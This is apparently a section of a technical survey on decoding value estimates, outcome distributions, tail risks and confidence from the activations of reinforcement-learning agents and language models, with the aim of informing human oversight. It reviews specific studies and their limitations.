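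The agent could ignore a hidden fact that changed only the spread of outcomes. If one version of B lost 90 in 1% of cases but still averaged 9, and the other always gave 9, knowing which version it faced would never change the agent's best choice.

This argument is about the total return, but an agent may still need to learn the spread of a quantity that affects that return. Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes that each use 9 units of charge on average. One always uses 9, and the other uses 5 or 13 with equal probability. With 10 units in the battery, the second route strands the robot half the time, but with 14 it never does. A robot that starts trips with many different charge levels therefore has to learn something equivalent to the distribution of charge use, because that spread changes its mean return.

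### Risk-sensitivity from altered training

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) studied meta-learned agents. These are networks with memory that train on a long series of randomly drawn tasks, and so learn to work out from experience which task they face. This training leads towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, in which the agent acts as if it updated the probabilities of the hidden facts by Bayes' rule and then took the action with the highest mean return. Such behaviour is risk-neutral because it depends on the return distribution only through its mean. The paper points out that an agent can act as if it held these probabilities without computing them internally.

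To produce risk-sensitive agents, the researchers changed how the environment responded during training. An outcome o that would normally follow action a with probability T(o|a) occurs instead with a probability proportional to

T(o|a) × e^(βV(o))

where V(o) is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value. A negative β makes bad outcomes more common than they really are. To a first approximation, the agent then values an action at its mean plus β times its variance.

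In the experiments, agents chose between an urn with a certain reward and an urn of ten mixed marbles, where green marbles were worth 1, white 0 and red −1. Five agents per setting faced all 66 possible mixtures. With β at −1, the agents mostly picked the certain urn. With β at 0 they were close to risk-neutral, and they became more willing to gamble as β increased. The pattern was similar when agents couldn't see the marbles and had to learn an urn's contents over 20 draws.

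The researchers measured choices and did not probe activations. A risk-averse agent of this kind may not represent the spread of outcomes at all. With β at −0.01, the altered environment makes B lose 2.7% of the time instead of 1%, and B's mean falls to 7.3, so an agent that compares only means will prefer A. An overseer who decoded this agent's chance of loss might get 2.7%, which is right for its training environment but almost three times the chance in the real one.

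Grau-Moya and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar situations separately, by adding a group of 20 agents trained on familiar colours. The more marbles of a new colour an urn contained, the more these agents disagreed about its value. Another agent received their average estimate and their disagreement as inputs. It became cautious about new colours if an earlier unfamiliar colour had brought losses, and bold if it had brought gains. Because the designers built the signal of ignorance into the system, the experiment doesn't show that a single agent would develop one.

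### Value inside policy networks

Many agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates value and helps train the actor. An overseer can read the critic's output directly, but designers can discard the critic after training. It would then be useful if the actor contained its own value estimate.

The actor doesn't need a value estimate to choose the best action, because adding 100 to the value of every action leaves the best action unchanged. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. The smallest representation that still allows perfect choices has only two states, "accept" and "reject". It omits the number of parts left to inspect, which affects the value.

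Trained actors retain more than this minimum. Garcin and colleagues used PPO, a common training algorithm, on a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They measured how much information each network's features carried about the discounted return that followed, using mutual information. Compared with the features of a single network shared by actor and critic, a separate critic's features carried 41% more information about the return, and a separate actor's carried 37% more. Features that help an actor choose actions, such as those that signal a nearby goal, may also predict the return.

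Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, so a feature that revealed only the spread of returns would also raise it. But it is a single number, so it can't separate information about the spread from information about the mean.

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in a PPO agent that played *Pong* and had separate policy and value networks. One of their probes was trained, without labels, to find a direction in the activations whose reading changed sign when the same position was presented from the other player's side, since one player's gain is the other's loss. The probe found value in late layers of the value network. In the policy network, the probe instead picked up which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, two features that also reverse when the players swap sides.

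A probe trained on the critic's outputs did find value in the policy network. However, a probe trained with labels can learn to compute value from the ball's position, just as the warehouse robot's probe computed danger from distance. The critic's labels were also poor, because it rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed the paddle. The project was exploratory, and the researchers did not measure their probes' accuracy.

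### Beliefs about hidden states

An agent needs more than a single value estimate to keep track of hidden facts. In theory, the ideal summary of past observations is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state of the world.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) looked for belief states in recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next. The networks learned to predict future reward in simulated versions of mouse experiments but took no actions, so the results apply only to agents that learn value without choosing actions.

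In one task, a reward came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, except in 10% of trials, when none came. The probability that no reward is coming should rise during the wait, from 10% at the start to 18% by the time half of the rewards would have arrived and 69% by the time 95% would have.

The researchers trained 12 networks of 50 units each, using only value as the target. They then fitted a linear readout from the networks' activity to the correct beliefs. On held-out trials it explained 67% of the variance in beliefs, compared with 41% for the same networks before training. In a version of the task where every odour brought a reward, the figures were 61% and 38%.

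The timing of the activity also matched. After an odour, networks trained with missing rewards mostly returned to their resting pattern soon after 2.8 seconds, when a reward was no longer possible. Every network trained without missing rewards took longer to return than any network trained with them.

Two further results limit what the readout shows. Networks with only two units predicted value accurately but encoded beliefs much less well, so good value estimates do not require full beliefs. The researchers could also decode beliefs from random networks whose internal connections had never been trained, if the starting weights were suitable. A large random network keeps traces of its recent inputs, and the decoder can learn to compute beliefs from those traces. The timing of the activity distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than the decoding did.

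An overseer can derive a distribution over outcomes from an agent's beliefs, even if the agent never had to predict one. In another task, the reward was 1 μl in some blocks of trials and 10 μl in others, with no signal to distinguish them. A 30% belief that the current block is a large-reward one amounts to a forecast of 10 μl with probability 30% and 1 μl with probability 70%. The overseer would have to know the reward in each block, because the belief contains only the probabilities of the blocks.

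Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran a similar search in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from a source with known hidden states. If b is the list of current probabilities for the hidden states, an ideal observer who sees symbol x updates it to

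b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source moves from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced it. The map still worked when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the reproduced fractal grew sharper as the network trained. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the map, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

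Their second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between the next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next output. The researchers found these distinctions only by combining activations from all layers, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed them.

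A model trained to predict outcomes is scored on the probabilities it assigns, so differences between distributions affect its score. An agent trained on reward only needs to learn the differences that change its mean return. Agents built on language models are usually trained first on prediction and then on reward, so they could inherit estimates of the spread of outcomes that training on reward alone would not have produced.

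### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates inside language models that solve problems step by step. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

The value probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of one layer. It learns by temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapping method that distributional agents also use. After each new token, the error is

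δ = γV(after the token) − V(before it)

and at the end of the answer it is the actual reward minus the last prediction. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors, so successive predictions have to agree with one another and the last has to agree with the result. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe fitted directly to the final result could rely on fixed features of the question. Yet their main test reads the probe just before the answer begins, when the model has seen nothing but the question.

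A "neuron" in this study is one number in the list of activations that a layer passes on. The researchers ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, then pruned the lowest-ranked. The probe's AUROC stayed roughly level even when fewer than 1% of the neurons were left, and the researchers call these remaining ones "value neurons". They found the same pattern in maths, science, coding and instruction-following tests, and in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families.

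The predictions were modestly accurate. Before the model answered, the average AUROC across four small models and two tests was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations, 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both tests. The value-neuron scores may be slightly inflated because they come from the best pruning level in each case. In a separate test at the end of the answer, AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

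**Prediction errors.** The researchers also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. They split answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer several times from the end of every paragraph. They used the share of correct completions as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error. They then trained a second probe to predict this error from the activations, and pruning it to a small set of neurons again made little difference. In the examples shown, one neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

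The researchers trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. Even for these larger changes, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model, and it was 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1. The signal was still useful for search. When they used the best layer's probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 72.3% across three models. Choosing at random gave 66.1%, and asking the model to rate the candidates gave 67.3%.

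To test whether the model depends on value neurons, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500. The unmodified model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-token probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
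| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing the layer 2 value neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed much less, with one rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

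The drop shows that the model needs these neurons for reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses an estimate of its own success. Losing such an estimate might make a model give up too early or fail to check its work, but it is hard to see why it would reduce maths accuracy to 1.2%. The contrast with factual recall could also arise because long answers have more steps that can go wrong. An extra 1% chance of error at each step cuts the success rate of a 100-step answer to 37%, but hardly affects a one-step answer. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the value signal and check whether the model became more or less persistent.

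Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The second matters because setting a very large activation to zero can disrupt a network whatever the activation represents. Extra controls in layer 2 partly address this problem. Removing neurons that other methods identify as unusually large or influential lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. But these controls cover only one layer, and the largest drop was in layer 5. The researchers also thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

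The value neurons probably predate training on reward. The researchers compared the original Qwen model with two versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems. They selected 1% of the neurons in each model as value neurons. About 44% of those in the original model were also selected in either trained version, compared with 1% expected by chance. This overlap could mean that prediction alone produces value-like information, but it could also reflect the confound, because a trained model can inherit unusually large activations from the original.

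### The special case of success or failure

When the reward can only be 0 or 1, a value readout determines the whole outcome distribution. If the mean is p, the reward is 1 with probability p, and the variance is p(1 − p). Tail measures also follow from p. For example, if p is 0.97, the worst 5% of cases are the 3% that fail and another 2% that succeed, so the CVaR at 5% is 0.4. The same reasoning works for any two known outcomes, such as in the blocks that delivered 1 or 10 μl.

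Xu and colleagues' probe comes close to this ideal, but it discounts future success by a factor of 0.99999 per token. A guaranteed success 16,000 tokens away therefore has a value of 0.85 instead of 1.

With three possible outcomes, an action's value no longer determines the probability of each. Suppose a coding assistant's task is worth 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails harmlessly and −100 if it deletes a database. A value of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of harmless failure, or a 90% chance of success, a 9.9% chance of harmless failure and a 0.1% chance of deletion. Actions A and B are ambiguous in the same way, since a perfect value readout returns 9 for both.

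Designers often avoid graded losses by scoring every failure as 0. The value readout then gives the full distribution of the reward, but an unfinished repair and a deleted database get the same score. An overseer who reads a 90% chance of success therefore can't tell how bad the other 10% might be.

### Decoding spread with the mean held fixed

No published study appears to have decoded the variance or tails of returns from an ordinary agent while holding the mean fixed. *Analogous neural representations underlying risky decision making in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Price, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. Its PPO agents inflated simulated balloons, earning more for a larger balloon but nothing if it burst. The average bursting size stayed the same for 50 balloons at a time, and the agents had to infer it. Activity in their recurrent layer followed this average, and in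 the highest-scoring agents the activity split into two groups, as if balloons were simply small or large. But the spread of bursting sizes around the average never changed, so the experiment could not show whether the agents represented that spread.

A direct test could use four gambles with the same mean:

| Gamble | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of losing 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
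| 5 or 13 at even odds | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 with probability 99%, −90 with probability 1% | 9 | 9.95 | 1% |
| 8 with probability 99%, 108 with probability 1% | 9 | 9.95 | 0 |

The cues and the decoding could follow the mouse experiment with Fixed and Variable odours. Unlike the mice, the agent would choose after each cue between the gamble and a sure payment that varied from trial to trial, so it would have to learn each gamble's mean. If the decoder could separate the first two gambles, that would show sensitivity to spread. The last two have the same variance, so separating them would show sensitivity to the tails.

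An agent can learn different mean values for two cues whose true means are equal. If the agent's estimate moves 1% of the way towards each result, a single loss of 90 lowers it from 9 to about 8. A decoder could then identify the risky cue from the drop in its estimated value after a recent loss. The experimenters would need to match the agent's learned values as well as the true means, and repeat the training many times with different random outcomes.

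They should also train a second agent with 200 quantile outputs on the same gambles, and a third on a version of the gambles where the spread affects the best choice, as it does for the robot with a limited battery. If the argument about mean-maximising agents is right, the decoder should work on the second and third agents but fail on the first. Testing only the first agent would prove little, since the decoder might fail because it is too weak.

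## Reading quantiles and tail probabilities from language models

The value readouts in the previous section gave a single number, the chance of a correct answer, but a forecast of a quantity contains more information. If a language model continues the same series of numbers many times, its answers form a distribution with a middle, a spread and tails. Researchers can estimate this distribution by running the model repeatedly, or try to read it from the activations before the model writes any digits.

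### Seven quantiles from Llama-2-7B

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried the second approach. Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 that writes each digit as a separate token. The size of a number therefore depends on tokens that come late, such as the decimal point. The experiment had four steps:

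1. The researchers generated series of 3 to 40 numbers from sine waves, other curves and random noise, on four scales from about ±1 to ±10,000.
2. They gave the model each series as text, ending in a comma, and recorded the activations at the last token in the last eight layers. This produced 32,768 numbers per series.
3. They had the model write the next number 100 times.
4. They trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of those 100 numbers from the activations: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%.

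The probe has two parts because ordinary losses would mostly reward accuracy on the largest numbers. One part predicts the order of magnitude, and the other predicts the value divided by that power of ten. For 347, the targets are 2 and 3.47, because 347 = 3.47 × 10².

In a simpler version that predicted only the mean, the median or the model's single most likely answer, the first part predicted the right power of ten more than 90% of the time. The two-part design also cut the squared error by 33% to 42% compared with an ordinary small neural network reading the same activations. A probe can therefore do badly because of its design, even when the information is in the activations.

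### The pinball loss on five numbers

The quantile probe learns by minimising the pinball loss. For a sampled number y and a forecast q of the quantile at share τ, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the model's continuations are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 40, and the probe has to forecast their 25% quantile.

| Forecast q | Total loss from numbers below q | Total loss from numbers above q | Average loss |
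|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

The best forecast is 12, which is the 25% quantile of these five numbers. If the largest number were 400 instead of 40, all three averages would rise by 18, so 12 would still be the best forecast. But the 97.5% quantile is the largest of the five numbers, so it would rise from 40 to 400.

Labels for extreme quantiles depend on very few samples. Even with 100 continuations, the 2.5% quantile is the third-lowest number, and another 100 continuations could easily give a different value.

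### Coverage on synthetic and real series

The range between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90% of the model's continuations. On the synthetic series, it contained between 90.5% and 91.3%, depending on the scale. The 95% intervals contained between 95.4% and 96.1%. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the 90% intervals contained slightly too few continuations, between 87.3% and 89.3%.

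The predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles correlated strongly with the distance in the samples, so this probe distinguishes narrow distributions from wide ones. Average coverage alone can't show this, because a probe that gave every series an interval of the same relative width could also achieve the right average. The probe's input may make the distinction fairly easy, because noisy series probably lead to more varied continuations. A second probe trained on the raw numbers alone would be a useful comparison.

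The individual tail quantiles were much less accurate than the coverage figures suggest. On the smallest scale, where the model's median forecasts lie between −1 and 1, the average error was 0.05 for the median, 0.16 for the 25% quantile, 0.40 for the 5% quantile and 0.58 for the 2.5% quantile. Average coverage can be right even when many intervals are too wide and others too narrow. Noise in the labels probably explains some of the error.

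The researchers then used about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, covering subjects such as births and airline passengers.

| Training data | Test data | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Real series from all 31 datasets | Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real series from four-fifths of the datasets | The remaining datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series | Real series | 67.7% |

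The first figure may overstate performance. The researchers cut many short series out of each long one and split them at random between the training and test sets, so the two sets can contain overlapping stretches of the same data. The synthetic results have the same weakness.

In the last row, about 32% of continuations fell outside the interval instead of the intended 10%. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that differences in scale caused much of the error. The continuations of real series ranged in size from about 0.001 to 10 trillion, while the synthetic data stopped at about 10,000, so the probe had no category for much larger numbers. An overseer who applied such a probe to unfamiliar data would get intervals that looked just as precise but missed three times as many of the model's answers as they should.

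### The model's distribution and the world's

These coverage figures compare the probe with the model's own continuations, not with what happened next in the series, so the readout estimates the spread of the model's outputs. Suppose a factory makes about 100 machines a day, with a 2% chance of a breakdown that stops production. If the model's continuations all lie between 98 and 102, a perfect probe will return that narrow range and omit the breakdown.

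The study makes one comparison with the true next number. On the smallest scale, the squared error was 0.0562 for the probe's forecast of the model's mean and 0.0555 for the mean of the model's samples. There was therefore no evidence that the probe had found a better forecast inside the model than the one in the model's answers, but it was much faster, taking 0.034 seconds compared with 1.59 seconds for a single continuation.

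The probe's target also leaves out part of the tail of the model's own distribution. The researchers sampled each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that make up at least 95% of the probability. If the model gives the first digit a 97% chance of being 1 and a 3% chance of being 9, this setting removes the 9. No sampled number will then start with 9, and the probe learns to assign such numbers zero probability.

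Language models' stated forecasts can have badly wrong tails. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 models to forecast how various series would continue, giving five quantiles from 10% to 90%. In one test, the models were given the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics, each of which later declined after a public-health intervention. More capable models gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear instead of exponential but still ended in a crash, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61.

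In forecasts of US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, most of the harm to accuracy came from the 90% quantile. More capable models raised it to follow the early growth, which made it far too high for ordinary seasons, while their 10% quantile hardly moved. Mentioning a possible reversal did not always prevent the error. When forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but then gave medians about seven million times too high.

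A probe that perfectly reproduced these forecasts would also reproduce their errors. The choice of score can also hide the problem. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a result would pass a single threshold, more capable models scored better.

Networks built specifically to forecast number series can fail in the tails too. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two of them, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, had coverage errors of more than ten percentage points at the 1% quantile, so results that should have occurred about 1% of the time occurred roughly 10% of the time or more. This failure is not inevitable, since two other models, Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, had smaller errors in the tails than in the middle.

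### Probabilities recovered from the laws of probability

A probe trained on a model's samples learns to reproduce the model's outputs, and a probe trained on true probabilities may calculate the answer itself. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to avoid both kinds of label by requiring only that the readouts obey a law of probability.

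Researchers asked Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open model from Google, 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. They paired each question with one about the opposite event, such as rolling any number other than 5. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the model's stated probabilities missed this total by 0.13 on average.

The method uses two small networks. The first compresses the activations at the end of a question into ten numbers, and the second reconstructs the activations from them. During training, the researchers flip the sign of the first of the ten numbers, z, and require the second network to produce the activations for the opposite question. They interpret z as the log odds of the event, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert it into a probability with the same logistic formula that linear probes use. Flipping the sign of z turns p into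 1 − p, as it should for opposite events. The training data include neither the true probabilities nor the ones the model stated. The researchers tested the method on 480 dice questions that were not in the training set.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
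| Stated, then rescaled so each pair adds up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |
| Stated for both events together, with reasoning | About 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Rescaling the stated pairs worked about as well, and asking the model about both events together and letting it reason worked better. A squared error of 0.101 corresponds to a typical error of about 32 percentage points, far too large to tell a 1% risk from a 20% risk. The linear probe fitted the training questions almost perfectly but failed on new dice.

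The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90. The method reads the final layer just before the model answers, so it may mostly be detecting the coming answer rather than a separate, better belief. With Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered probabilities were again more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate.

The rule for opposite events holds equally well if z has the wrong sign, which makes likely events look unlikely. This happened with earlier layers of Gemma. At layer 25 of 41, for example, the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the true ones.

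The scale of z is also undetermined, so Zhu and colleagues had to choose a scaling factor. Multiplying every z by the same number keeps each pair of probabilities adding up to 1, but it has a large effect on the estimated probabilities of rare events. For example, a probability of 1% has log odds of about −4.6. Halving the log odds gives about 9%, and doubling them gives about 0.01%.

A stricter rule, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, could settle both questions. For a fair die, each of the six readouts would have to be 1/6. With the wrong sign, each would be 5/6 and the total would be 5. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding further laws of probability, such as the rule for two events happening together, but have not tested them.

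### Why rare events are harder

Dice have known probabilities, but in most applications researchers have to estimate the probability of an event by sampling. If an event has probability p, the number of samples needed to estimate it with a relative standard error r is

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For a relative standard error of 20%, this means collecting about 25 examples of a rare event.

| Probability of the event | Chance that it appears in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 20% relative standard error |
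|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 225 |
| 1% | 63% | About 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | About 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 250,000 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | About 25 million |

With 100 samples, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.1% is usually zero. If the event appears once, the estimate is 1%, which is ten times too high. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

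Pooling samples from many inputs makes it possible to train a probe. With 10,000 inputs and 100 samples each, an event with a probability of 0.1% will appear about 1,000 times. The probe can learn from these examples if the activations for dangerous inputs have something in common.

Pooling results across inputs cannot confirm the reading for any single input. Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 inputs a 0.1% chance of disaster, but the true chance is 10% for ten of them and zero for the rest. The average is 0.1%, so the probe is calibrated on the group, yet its reading is far too low for all ten dangerous inputs. An overseer would need about 25,000 runs of a single input to check its 0.1% reading by ordinary sampling.

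Forecasters of extreme weather have developed stricter tests for groups of forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) warns that forecasts can be calibrated overall but poor for extremes, and uses a test called tail calibration. This test requires forecasts to be right about both how often extreme events happen and how far they exceed the threshold. A readout could be right about how often losses reach 50 or more but still fail the test by treating every such loss as a loss of 50.

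Standard recalibration does not necessarily correct the tails of a forecast. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Allen, 2026) proposes dividing the possible results into ranges, recalibrating the forecast within each range, and then rescaling so that each range has the right total probability. The method produced well-calibrated forecasts of extreme events, but it needs past examples of those events, so it can't be used for a disaster that has never happened.

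### Checking one reading with fewer samples

If the rare event is something a language model writes, researchers can check a single reading more easily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how often models answer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

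The researchers use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the altered one counts as 0.001 of an answer each time it appears. The weighted average over all samples estimates the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer.

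This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and estimated probabilities around 0.01% from 500 samples. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples. An event of probability 0.01% appears on average only once in 10,000 samples, so the comparison is rough for events that rare.

Importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models. Researchers can compute this for text, but not for a factory breakdown or a fall in prices, unless they have a simulator whose probabilities they know. For those events, an overseer would still need many real or simulated outcomes.

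### How far into the tail the readouts reach

The most extreme quantiles Piskorz and colleagues tested were 2.5% and 97.5%. Even a perfect readout at these levels would miss action B's 1% chance of losing 90, just as an agent with ten quantile outputs does. Adding CVaR to the outputs, with the joint loss described earlier, would reveal the danger, but only if the training samples included enough of these large losses.

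Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, trained a probe to predict another long-tailed distribution, the length of a model's answers to the same prompt. In some of their examples, the longest sampled answer was three or four times the median length. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and outputs a probability for each range of lengths. It learned from 16 answers per prompt, too few to show a 1% tail for any one prompt, and the researchers scored only the median of its predicted distribution.

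The dice study doesn't score rare events separately either. Its test questions include dice with very unlikely results, such as a total of 6 from six six-sided dice, which has a probability of 1 in 46,656, but mistakes about such rare events barely change the squared error. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues, which a later section covers, reads the chance that a forecast is correct, not the chance of an extreme result.

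*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies much smaller probabilities, from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Each is the probability that a small language model's top prediction is a particular token when the input is random text of a given kind. The models have only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could use existing results from about 4.3 billion inputs as the ground truth. For a one-in-a-billion event, that many inputs give only about four examples, so the ground truth is itself uncertain by about half.

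The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event has a probability of one in a million, the method could reach it in six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. It starts with a large set of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these, changes the copies slightly, and repeats this with a higher threshold. Multiplying the fractions kept at each step gives the estimate.

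This method was the least biased of those tested, but its errors varied widely between tokens, and some estimates were far too low. The researchers trace some of the worst cases to their assumptions about how common extreme activations are. An older method, which recombines parts of recorded activations into new ones, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. It scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero.

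These estimates come from an outside algorithm that uses the model's activations to calculate how often an output would occur across a population of inputs, not from a forecast the model has made. They could help developers decide whether to release a model, but an overseer could not use them to identify which particular action to stop.

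## Internal confidence and its effect on a model's choices

Researchers have studied a model's estimate of its chance of being right, usually called confidence, more than any other internal estimate, because language models often give wrong answers and every exam question with a known answer provides a label. One-in-a-million outputs are hard to study because they almost never happen.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that these predictions remained accurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and that the predicted chance of a correct answer tended to rise when the prompt contained useful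 hints. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, but the probes later failed on negated sentences. In 2026, researchers have studied when confidence forms, whether different measures of it agree, and whether models act on it.

### Confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Kale prompted each model for its chance of success before it answered, and for its confidence in the answer afterwards. Kale also trained linear probes to predict whether the answer was correct from the activations at the end of each of these prompts.

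The best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every subject, by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. Their ECE was also lower, but that comparison favours the probes because they were trained on correctness labels for the same kind of question. Their calibration was best in the middle layers, typically 16 to 24, and often got worse in the last layers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise describes probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

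Probes that read the activations after the answer are more accurate, but they come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Kale therefore trained another predictor on the activations before the answer. It learned to predict the later probe's probability instead of the final result, because a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 is more informative than a label of "correct".

| Average AUROC | Probe before the answer | Predictor trained on the later probe | Probe after the answer |
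|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

These averages imply that the method closed 53% to 72% of the gap. Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps by averaging the ratios over models. The new predictor was better calibrated than an ordinary probe even with only 25 training examples, although the probe that supplied its targets had used the full training set.

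The predictors also worked on new datasets in the same subject, but did much worse in a different subject. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in probes trained on maths. The probes' improvements in calibration didn't reliably carry over to code and factual questions.

### Agreement between measures of confidence

If a model had a single internal confidence, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this with five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0.

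Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as equivalent. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.25 between labels and that choice. One likely reason is that the numbers hardly varied, since 87% were 90 or higher.

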